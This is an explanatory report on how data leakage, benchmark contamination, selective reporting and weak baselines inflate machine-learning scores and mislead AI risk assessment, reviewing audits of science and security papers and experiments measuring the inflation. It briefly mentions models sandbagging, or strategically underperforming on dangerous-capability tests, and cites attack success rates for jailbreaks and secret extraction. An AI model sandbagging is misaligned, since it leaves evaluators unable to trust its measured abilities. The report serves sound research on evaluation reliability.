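# How inflated machine-learning results distort the evidence on AI risk

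## How a machine-learning score becomes evidence about AI risk

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Researchers usually report how good the rule is as a score, such as the share of exam questions a language model answers correctly or the share of fake videos a detector catches. People who judge the risks of AI rely on these scores to estimate what future systems will be able to do, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and choose which safeguards to trust.

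Many reported machine-learning scores are inflated, meaning they are higher than the system would reach under the conditions the claim is about. This can happen without dishonesty, through a programming error or a test that is little like the setting where the system would be used.

### What the scores mean

An engineer building a spam filter collects 10,000 emails and labels each one "spam" or "genuine". The filter learns from 8,000 of them, the training set. The engineer withholds the other 2,000, the test set, until the filter has finished learning, so that they can stand in for new mail. Suppose the test set holds 200 spam emails and 1,800 genuine ones. The filter correctly flags 160 of the spam emails and wrongly flags 90 of the genuine ones.

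Accuracy is the share of all cases the filter gets right, which here is 160 plus 1,710 out of 2,000, or 93.5%. A filter that never flags anything would still score 90%, because it would be right about all 1,800 genuine emails. This do-nothing filter is a baseline, the simpler or older method with which researchers compare a new one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that where one kind of case heavily outnumbers the other, a model can reach high accuracy by always predicting the common kind. A paper that leaves out the baseline, or picks a weak one, can make a mediocre system look impressive even if all its figures are correct.

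For this reason researchers often report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of spam the filter catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine emails it wrongly flags, here 90 of 1,800, or 5%. Both rates depend on the cut-off the engineer picks, because the filter gives each email a score and counts it as spam if the score is above the cut-off. Google's *Classification*, a page from the company's machine-learning course, describes a made-up classifier that catches about 75% of spam at a false positive rate of 25% with one cut-off, and about 95% at a false positive rate of 40% with another.

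AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how good the scores are without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that the filter scores a random spam email above a random genuine one. Suppose three spam emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The spam email has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user will face at a particular cut-off. It also doesn't account for the base rate (how common spam is in the user's own mail), which helps determine what fraction of the alarms are right.

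Any of these figures can be imprecise if the test set is small. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a model for predicting civil wars whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUROC was 0.85, but they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, a range that includes both poor and excellent predictors.

Researchers usually test and compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, leading models were scoring above 80% by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce for governments.

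These scores are reliable only if the test is fair. Leakage makes a test unfair by giving a model or its designers information that would not be available in real use, so the score comes out too high. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that set out to predict which patients had high blood pressure. The model's inputs included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A model can do very well on such a test by learning that people who take the drugs have the condition. But its predictions would be useful only for patients who have not been diagnosed, and they would not yet be taking the drugs.

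Leakage is common. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Of the several types of leakage, contamination matters most for language models. It occurs when a model's training text contains the benchmark's questions or answers. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose it.

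### Rerunning the code, checking the analysis, trusting the test

People who ask whether a published result "holds up" may mean any of three things, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A reader may want to know whether someone else can run a paper's code on its data and get the same number, which is called computational reproducibility. This is worth checking, but code with a bug can give the same wrong number every time, which is why Princeton University calls reproducibility in this sense too narrow a standard. *IEEE Access*, an engineering journal, gives a "Code Reviewed" badge to papers whose code runs and produces the outputs described. The badge doesn't show that the finding is right. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes that journals require a verifier to identify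 the paper's claims and compare the new results with the old, and that they give no credit for code that merely runs.

A reported score may be wrong because the analysis contains errors. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on civil war prediction that had shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, and these were exactly the four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the AUROC scale in the other. Sharing the code did not prevent the errors, but it allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find them, which nobody could have done by reading the papers alone.

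They may also want to know whether the test resembles the conditions the model will be used in. A paper can meet the other two standards and still fail this one. Models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did badly on X-rays from another, because hospitals produce their images in subtly different ways. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it is used on. In another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, a study on diagnosing autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so its score overstated how well the model would work in practice.

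Tests of language models may also lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut that would not help it answer an open question. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the overall pattern of systems doing well in tests before release but worse in real conditions.

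Definitions of "reproducibility" vary. Here it means that a paper's data and methods yield its reported findings without errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use a more demanding definition, in which an independent team reaches the same finding with a changed method or dataset. On any definition, a failure to reproduce a finding doesn't prove the claim false. It may only mean that the evidence was weaker than it looked, or that the claim is true in narrower circumstances.

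### Who uses the results

Capability forecasters plot the scores of successive models against time and extend the trend. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, report that AI agents could complete, about 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and that this task length had been doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, by 2030 agents would handle tasks that take a human expert several days. The pace has since picked up. METR, which measures these task lengths, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

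How much inflation matters to a forecaster depends on whether it is constant or grows from one model to the next. If every measured task length is twice the true one, the forecast is early by one doubling time, a tolerable error of seven months at the older rate and under four at the newer. If the inflation grows, the estimated growth rate is wrong too, and the error increases the further ahead one forecasts.

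Safety evaluators want to know whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Many AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, under which they apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back if it turns out to have such an ability. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Most combine several sorts of evidence, but xAI and a smaller developer called Magic tied their thresholds to benchmark scores, so a score inflated by a few points could in principle change what either company does. Governments also test models. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Evaluators also use published results on protective tools, such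 as how well a detector catches fakes or a filter stops harmful requests.

Policymakers mostly take a study's conclusion, and they are the least able to check it. They also write benchmark scores into law. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks. Makers of high-risk systems will use them to show that the systems are accurate and robust, and regulators will use them to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system could then win approval by scoring well on a test that is no longer informative. Flawed research has already influenced policy in economics. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recall that governments cited a 2010 paper linking high public debt to slow growth when they argued for spending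 cuts, and that researchers who later tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors.

### Which way the errors push

If a paper reports that a language model can break into computer systems at a higher rate than it would outside the test, anyone who takes the figure at face value will believe attackers are better equipped than they are. A paper on ways around a model's safeguards can also overstate the danger by reporting too high an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the model to do what the safeguards should prevent.

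An inflated score for a protective tool leads people to underestimate risk rather than overestimate it. An election office that buys a deepfake detector because of an inflated AUROC will think itself safer than it is, and so will a company whose defence against hackers worked only on the attacks its designers had in mind.

An inflated capability score can raise estimates of misuse risk while lowering estimates of malfunction risk. If a medical model's benchmark score is too high, people who worry about misuse will overestimate how much it could help a malicious user, while the hospital that installs it will underestimate how often it makes mistakes.

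A published score can also be too low, because it depends heavily on whether the testers let the model reason at length, give it tools, and word the question well. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own test of a model's abilities gives a lower bound, since somebody with more computing power or a better set-up may get more out of the model. Models can also strategically underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments.

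Academic papers have a version of this problem because they test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It used an index of general capability to compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing by about four points a year. Yet roughly half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on.

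The size of that lag is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date, and among the 746 papers that did state it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to state the date may also test newer models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the tests with a better model, so they cannot tell how many of the papers' conclusions would change. Still, someone who learned what AI can do from this literature would probably have an outdated picture.

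These errors don't cancel out. A security team that believed inflated figures for both an AI's ability to attack and the strength of a defence would be wrong about both. Whether inflated results make AI look more or less dangerous overall is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how large each error is and which results people rely on.

### Why inflation is expected

Researchers need to publish, and in some fields that requires a winning score. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists, in which all three language-technology researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. Those who worked on human-computer interaction, or on systems and privacy, felt no such pressure. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the pressure depends on a field's customs. Standards can also fall without anyone cheating. *Winning Reviews,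 Losing Discovery?* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Smaldino and McElreath, argues that if journals and hiring committees reward the practices that yield the most papers, those practices spread.

Researchers tend not to publish failures, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes the published record as positively biased for this reason. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the spam filter, all with a true accuracy of 93.5%. On 2,000 test emails, luck alone moves each measured accuracy by about half a percentage point (the standard error is √(0.935 × 0.065 / 2,000), or 0.0055). If the luck is independent from version to version, the best of the 20 will score about 94.5% on average. With only 200 test emails, it will score about 96.5%. A team that reports only the best version publishes an inflated result, even though every number in the paper is a real measurement.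 Citations may make the problem worse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, findings that fail to replicate attract more citations than findings that replicate.

Companies also have a commercial incentive to report high scores. They put benchmark scores in their launch announcements and spend heavily to get them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Spending more on a test isn't an error in itself, but a customer with an ordinary budget won't get the same performance.

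Peer review is supposed to catch the mistakes, but it is badly placed to do so. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences are unpaid and have a few weeks to assess papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Few reviewers have the time or computing power to rerun an experiment, and often they have no code to run, because neither NeurIPS nor ICLR, another leading conference, generally requires authors to release it. Mistakes that get through tend to stay uncorrected, because the large conferences have had no official way to attach a correction to a paper or publish a refutation beside it. Researchers who find an error often post about it on social media instead. In 2026, NeurIPS took a step towards changing this by opening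 a track for papers that try to reproduce earlier work.

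## Reviews that count errors in published papers

Researchers can find out how common inflated results are by collecting the papers on a subject and checking each one for mistakes. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan compiled 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. Their May 2024 list has 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews.

### Leakage across the sciences

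Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, several of them elementary. Some researchers test a model on the same data it learned from, or leave the same case in both the training and test sets. Others fill in missing values or choose the model's inputs before they set the test data aside, so the test data influence the model. An input can also give away the answer, as the blood-pressure drugs did.

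Leakage can be subtler than this. The training and test sets may be separate but still unsuited to the study's claim. One study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images trained and tested its model on images of the same patients, although its claim was about new patients. A forecasting model may be trained on events that happened after the ones it is tested on. The test cases may also be unrepresentative of the cases the claim covers.

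The total of 648 doesn't show what share of papers have these problems, and that share varies widely between reviews. In Princeton University's list, a review of legal research found leakage in 156 of 171 papers (91%), while one in neuroimaging found it in 18 of 122 (15%). Differences between fields can't fully explain the variation, because two reviews of radiology papers found rates of 26% and 78%. The review with the higher rate reported five kinds of leakage and the other three, so the gap may partly reflect what each team looked for.

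Only 20 of the 41 reviews state both how many papers they examined and how many had leakage. Together, they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Without the review of law papers, the share is 48%. Neither figure is a sound estimate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that documented failures and would have left out a review of 100 papers that found none.

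The law review supplied 156 of the 354 papers added when the count grew from 294 to 648, and another of the added reviews dates from 2001. The growth therefore doesn't mean that leakage is spreading.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound rather than a prevalence estimate. "Lower bound" seems fair for a count of affected papers, since most of the reviewers read only the papers and would have missed errors in the code. The list is good evidence that leakage is widespread, because in 11 of the 20 reviews with full figures, more than half the papers had it. But it doesn't show how far each score would fall if someone fixed the leak, which may be trivial or may account for the whole result.

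The survey also covers only scientists who use machine learning to make claims about their own subject, such as medicine or politics. It leaves out research on new machine-learning methods, and therefore most papers about language models. Its main lesson for assessing AI risk is how easily competent people make these mistakes. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

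### Security papers

Research on computer security bears more directly on AI risk, since it produces many of the detectors and defences that people would rely on. In the best-known audit, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security venues for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. They also surveyed the papers' authors and measured the effect of the pitfalls in four areas of security.

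Besides leakage, the list of ten, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reproduces in full, includes weak baselines, neglect of the base rate, tests confined to the laboratory and unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. Princeton University's list shows 22 of the same 30 papers as affected, presumably because it covers only leakage. The share of flawed papers is 73% or 100%, depending on what counts as a flaw.

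That audit predates modern language models. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), including Arp, carried out a similar audit in *Chasing Shadows* of papers that use or study such models. They searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of eight leading security and software-engineering conferences and kept all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work. Two people independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then met to settle their differences.

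| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected throughout (of 72) | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 53 | None, but nobody can repeat the test exactly |
| Data leakage | The model learned from test data, or from data it would not have in real use | 15 | Too high |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model receives only part of it | 14 | Usually too low |
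| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend their findings to models they didn't test | 14 | None, but the claim is too broad |
| Prompt sensitivity | The authors give every model the same instructions, or vague ones | 13 | Either way |
| Model collapse | The model learned from text that other models wrote | 10 | Usually too low |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model marked the answers and nobody checked its marking | 8 | Either way |
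| Spurious correlations | The model relies on irrelevant features, such as variable names | 4 | Too high |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checked training data from the internet for tampering | 3 | Unclear |

Every one of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers identified. Many of these pitfalls were cases of model ambiguity, which means that a paper omitted at least one of several details about its model, such as the version date or level of compression. These omissions make the work hard to check, but they don't inflate its results. Of the nine pitfalls, only leakage and spurious correlations mainly push scores up.

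The figure for leakage is also less certain than it looks. Evertz and colleagues report that 47 papers, or 65%, either contain leakage or are likely to. In 27 of them, the reviewers marked the leakage as "likely present", meaning that they thought it probable but had no explicit evidence. Without those 27 papers, the share falls to 28%. The reviewers usually chose this label because the test data had been public before the developer finished collecting the model's training text. Since companies rarely disclose their models' training data, this applies to many tests of commercial models on public data, and the reviewers were instructed in their guidelines to expect the label in most cases.

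Even the plain "present" label could rest on an assumption, because the guidelines allowed it when researchers widely believe that a model saw the data. The reviewers also found leakage hard to judge. Agreement between their independent verdicts was 0.28 for leakage and 0.69 for model ambiguity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Evertz and colleagues then tested whether models had memorised one public dataset, PrimeVul, a collection of real security flaws in well-known software. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first half of each of 100 pieces of code and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 notes in which programmers described changes to code. No model reproduced any item, even approximately. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model might have learned which pieces of code are flawed without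 being able to recite them. But papers that use datasets like PrimeVul would get the "likely present" label, so the label probably overstates the problem somewhat.

### What the pitfalls did to results

To see how much leakage could matter, Evertz and colleagues caused some deliberately. They measured it with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

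F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The spam filter described earlier caught 80% of the spam, so its recall is 0.80. Of its 250 alarms, 160 were correct, so its precision is 0.64. Together, these give an F1 of 0.71.

Researchers trained a small model to spot security flaws in code, using three public datasets, then retrained it with part of the test set mixed into the training data. When 20% of the test set leaked, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it continued to rise almost linearly as more leaked. Simple memorisation would produce roughly this increase. If a model scores 0.5 on new cases and gets the leaked 20% entirely right, its overall score rises by about 0.1. A gain of that size could easily decide which of two methods looks better. But the researchers trained the model on the leaked answers ten times, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of training a large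 model on a test question that appears once among billions of web pages.

Their other experiments concern errors that can push a result in either direction:

- **Model versions.** With one version of GPT-4, a hate-speech detector caught 82% of hateful posts, and with another it caught 41%. Attempts to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on another. Compression mattered even more for an open model, CodeLlama 7b, where heavy compression raised the attack success rate from 18% to 70%.
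- **Truncated inputs.** About half of the flawed functions in the three datasets were longer than 512 tokens (word fragments), which was the limit of at least one model in eight of the 15 papers on detecting flaws. The model may never have received the line that contained the flaw.
- **Training on AI output.** A small coding model that learned from its own output for ten generations produced steadily stranger code.

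The results on model versions seem the most important for safety. An attack success rate reported for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be wrong by a factor of more than three for someone using another version, and the reader couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low. Evertz and colleagues offer all of these numbers as illustrations, not estimates of the typical error.

Papers on the safety of generative AI did no better than the rest. On average they had 20% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 28% for papers on repairing software flaws and 15% for papers on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to find bugs.

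### Audits by AI

Evertz and colleagues needed 15 people to review 72 papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers at less than 50 cents each. The papers came from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal TMLR. One run of the model looked for mistakes, and another tried to weed out false alarms and marked the mistakes that might affect a paper's results or how readers interpret them.

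The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. The average number flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 for NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 for ICLR. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a typo in a formula or a table that didn't match the text, but the checker marked at least one potentially serious mistake in 31% of the NeurIPS papers. In one ICLR paper, a faulty step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

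The authors reviewed 316 of the flags and judged 263 of them, or 83%, to be real mistakes. All 316 came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported something serious, so the 83% figure may not hold for papers in general. Some false alarms had trivial causes. In one paper, the software that converted the PDF to text lost a square-root sign, and GPT-5 reported the resulting formula as wrong.

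False alarms alone probably don't explain the upward trend. Even if every flag from 2021 was right, over a third of those from 2025 would have to be wrong for the NeurIPS increase to disappear. Longer appendices don't seem to explain the trend either, because the number still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

The more serious limitation is that Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design. They sensibly wanted mistakes with a clear right answer, but this meant the checker didn't look for weak baselines or unrepresentative tests. A paper with flawless algebra could still report a badly inflated score. Their results are evidence that peer review misses a lot of errors, but only indirect evidence about inflation.

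The checker also missed errors, finding 60% of the 90 that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of their own papers. Newer models do far better on comparable tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on studies that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models detected around 30% of the errors, and the best model of July 2026 detected 99%.

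But a checker that finds nearly every real error may still report many false ones. In November 2026, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers after an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the audit and reported that the 50,000 papers got only a superficial check for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from just 659 papers, including the 200 most cited, that Claude had read in detail.

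Many of the reported errors turned out to be Claude's own mistakes. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check a few that concerned papers Torrey knew. The first was a paper's claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but the evidence supported it and it was certainly not an error. Claude's proposed correction depended on a single calibration method that astronomers generally avoid relying on. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written one of the studies that the audit cited against it. A few examples can't establish how many of the 872 reported errors are wrong, but they are enough to make that total unusable until specialists have checked the list.

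GPT-5 probably did well and a newer model badly because they had different tasks. Whether a formula is right has a definite answer, but whether "simulations match observations" is an overstatement depends on what specialists regard as a good match. Experience in mathematics fits this explanation. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all the mistakes were real. Deciding whether a test supports a claim about real-world performance is often more like the astrophysics case, which makes the search for inflated results harder to automate.

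AI checking may already be changing what gets published. Mathematician Tim Gehrunger used AI to search mathematics preprints for counterexamples and reported the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The search found major errors in 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which could explain the drop, although the later figure rests on only those two papers. If the habit spreads, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that AI checkers can't find, and a clean report from a checker will be weaker evidence that a paper is correct.

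### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to catch leakage before publishing, so they propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. The answers must explain why the test data could not have influenced the model, why each input is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the population the claim is about. They say that most papers make none of these arguments in full.

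Nineteen researchers from computer science, medicine, the social sciences and other fields wrote a longer checklist, REFORMS, which has 32 items. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that it also covers errors of interpretation. A paper may report an accurate score and then claim, without evidence, that the model is ready for hospitals where it was never tried. It may also fail to state how uncertain the score is, or to define what the model predicts.

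There is little evidence that these forms work. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their info sheet to the four civil-war papers in which they had found leakage, and concluded that it would have exposed the problem each time. But they already knew what was wrong with those papers, and had designed the questions around the types of leakage they knew about. A fair trial would involve giving the form to authors who don't know whether they have made a mistake, and comparing their papers with papers by authors who didn't get it. The announcement of REFORMS reports no such trial. It cites research in other fields where reporting standards improved the quality of papers, but says a checklist is far from enough.

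A compulsory question would probably help somewhat. The authors in Evertz and colleagues' sample didn't mention most of their pitfalls, and the question would at least make them answer. A written answer also gives critics something specific to dispute. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers unless the authors share their code and data, and that a wrong answer may reassure an otherwise suspicious reviewer. For example, an author who doesn't know that the same patient appears in both sets will state in good faith that the sets are separate.

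## Experiments that measure how much leakage inflates a score

Reviews can show how many papers contain a leak, but they rarely show how much the leak raised the score. To measure this effect, researchers analyse the same data twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, and compare the results. Some mistakes barely change the score, while others can make random numbers look like an excellent predictor.

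### How each kind of leak works

Kapoor and Narayanan sort their eight types of leakage into three groups by cause. Four types arise because researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart. The most basic mistake is to have no test set. A model that stores every case and predicts the outcome of the most similar stored case would then score 100%, because each case is most similar to itself.

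Duplicates have the same effect on whichever cases appear in both the training and test sets, and researchers can create them without noticing. If fraudulent transactions are very rare in a dataset, researchers may oversample them, meaning they copy them so that they have more influence on training. Suppose they do this until there are five copies of each fraudulent transaction, and then put a random fifth of the data in the test set. A fraudulent transaction in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set 99.8% of the time.

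Other kinds of preparation leak much less. Researchers often rescale their data using the average of each column. If they include the test cases in that average, those cases influence what the model learns only slightly, because one case in 1,000 barely changes an average and the average doesn't reveal that case's outcome. Using the whole dataset to choose a model's inputs, or features, is riskier because it uses the outcomes of the test cases.

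An illegitimate feature, like the blood-pressure drugs described earlier, directly reveals the outcome. The model needs to learn only one rule, and its score can approach 100%. Recognising such a feature takes knowledge of the subject, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this group further.

In the remaining three types, the test set doesn't represent the cases the claim is about. In the first, the test cases are related to the training cases. Proteins in the same family resemble one another, so a model trained on a protein's relatives may predict its function well and still fail on a new family. In the second, the model trains on data from after the test period. A fraud detector trained on December's transactions and tested on those from the previous June has already learned from later examples of the scams that were new in June. In the third, a biased choice of test cases makes the test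 easier than the real task, even though the model has learned nothing improper.

### A near-perfect score from random numbers

The best-known demonstration of a leak is in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. They simulate 50 cases, half in each of two classes, and give each case 5,000 random numbers as features. The features are unrelated to the classes, so any model will misclassify 50% of new cases.

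The analysis begins by picking the 100 features that correlate best with the classes across all 50 cases. It then tests a model by cross-validation, which means splitting the cases into several groups, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until every group has been left out once. The model gives each test case the class of the most similar training case. Over 50 simulations, its average error was 3%.

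With so few cases, many random features correlate with the classes by chance. The standard deviation of the correlation is about 0.14, and the best 2% of the features average about 0.35. A feature gets into that 2% because its values point to the right class in most of the 50 cases, including those later used for testing. Each feature predicts these cases only weakly, but the model combines 100 of them. If the features simply voted, their combined signal would be nearly four times the random scatter, and the vote would almost never be wrong about a test case. The features have no relation to the classes of new cases, so the vote would do no better than chance on them.

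The remedy is to choose the features again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training groups. The estimated error is then about 50%, as it should be.

Real studies are usually less extreme than the textbook simulation. *K-fold cross-validation*, a Stanford University course page, warns against the same mistake with an example in which a researcher picks 20 of 1,000 gene measurements from 200 people. By a rough calculation, if half the people had cancer and none of the genes were connected to it, a vote of the chosen 20 would still appear to be right about 80% of the time. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so if the textbook simulation had 5,000 cases instead of 50, a vote of the best 100 features would get more than a third of the test cases wrong.

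### Two comparisons on real data

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of many leaks on 2,047 public datasets. All are tabular, with one row per case, and the task is always to choose between two outcomes. The median dataset has 1,901 cases and 18 features. Most experiments used logistic regression and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

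In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) made 600 comparisons covering five leaks and three kinds of model, using a smaller collection of eight datasets, two of them artificial. For most comparisons, both researchers kept the data split and the model the same and changed only the leak.

| Mistake | Rise in AUROC, Roth | Rise in AUROC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with averages from the whole dataset | 0.000 | 0.000 |
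| Filling in missing values from the whole dataset | – | −0.001 |
| Choosing features on the whole dataset | 0.001 with few features, 0.018 with many | 0.019 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test cases included | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Copying test cases into the training set | 0.013 to 0.026 in flexible models (10% copied) | 0.015 (20% copied) |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | – |
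| Reporting the best of ten models on the test data | 0.040 | – |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.016 or 0.045 | – |
| Ignoring the order of time | 0.023 | – |

They agree that most leaks in preparing the data hardly matter. Roth tabulates nine tests of such leaks. Eight changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001, and the ninth, which combined three leaky steps, lowered it by 0.007. Even when Roth cut the datasets down to 50 cases, rescaling added only 0.005. Roth points out that textbooks warn about this leak most prominently.

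Replacing categories with their average outcome inflates scores much more. A researcher might replace each person's postcode with the share of people there who defaulted on a loan. If only two people in the data share a postcode, and one of them is in the test set, that person's own outcome makes up half of their new input. Sharma tested this with a made-up category that had no connection to the outcome. Logistic regression's score rose by 0.059 when each category held about two cases, 0.029 with five and 0.006 with fifty. A large dataset therefore doesn't prevent the problem if its categories are small. The biggest gain in Sharma's main test, 0.098, came from a survey with 6,366 respondents.

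Copied test cases inflate scores more for models that can memorise better. In Sharma's test, random forests gained 0.026 and logistic regression 0.007. A model that ranked every copied case perfectly would have gained about 0.036 on average, so even the forests ranked some of them imperfectly. In Roth's most extreme setting, with 30% of the test cases copied, decision trees with no size limit gained about 0.07.

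Sharma's averages probably understate how much leakage inflates scores on hard problems. Five of the eight datasets were so easy that an analysis without leakage already scored above 0.95, which left little room for inflation. On the other three, copying test cases added 0.037 on average and the category leak added 0.057. However, two of those three are the artificial datasets, and even all eight are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the category leak's average effect across all eight runs from 0.006 to 0.049.

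### How much does picking the best result add?

Roth's largest figures in the table come from selection, which means using the test score to decide what to report. The best of ten models on the test data scored 0.040 higher than a model picked at random. Only part of that gain is inflation, because the top-scoring model is often better as well as lucky. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on a dataset of typical size and about 10% on one with 10,000 cases.

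The 90% figure looks too high. To separate luck from real differences, Roth assumes that the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds measures luck alone. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes during training.) That gain was 0.045 in one of Roth's experiments and 0.016 in another, and Roth doesn't reconcile the two. Even the lower figure may be high for a typical dataset. On the median dataset, a random forest's score varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0027. The best of ten draws should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, a gain of only 0.004.

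Picking the best model also added 0.035 on datasets cut to 100,000 cases, where luck has little effect. If models really differ by about that much on smaller datasets too, inflation on a typical smaller dataset could be as low as 0.005.

The comparison itself also has a problem. When Roth allowed only one model, there was nothing to select, so the leaky and clean scores should have matched, but the leaky score was 0.021 lower on average. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should mostly cancel out over 2,047 datasets. Other researchers can't easily find the cause because Roth has not yet released the raw results. This kind of selection probably adds between 0.005 and 0.04 to the score on an ordinary dataset. It adds more on very small ones. With 50 cases, the gain was 0.115, far more than real differences between the models seem able to explain.

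Researchers can also choose which measure to report. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets, using six common measures, including accuracy and F1. The choice of measure changed which model scored higher on 31% of the datasets.

### Why leakage can be common and often harmless

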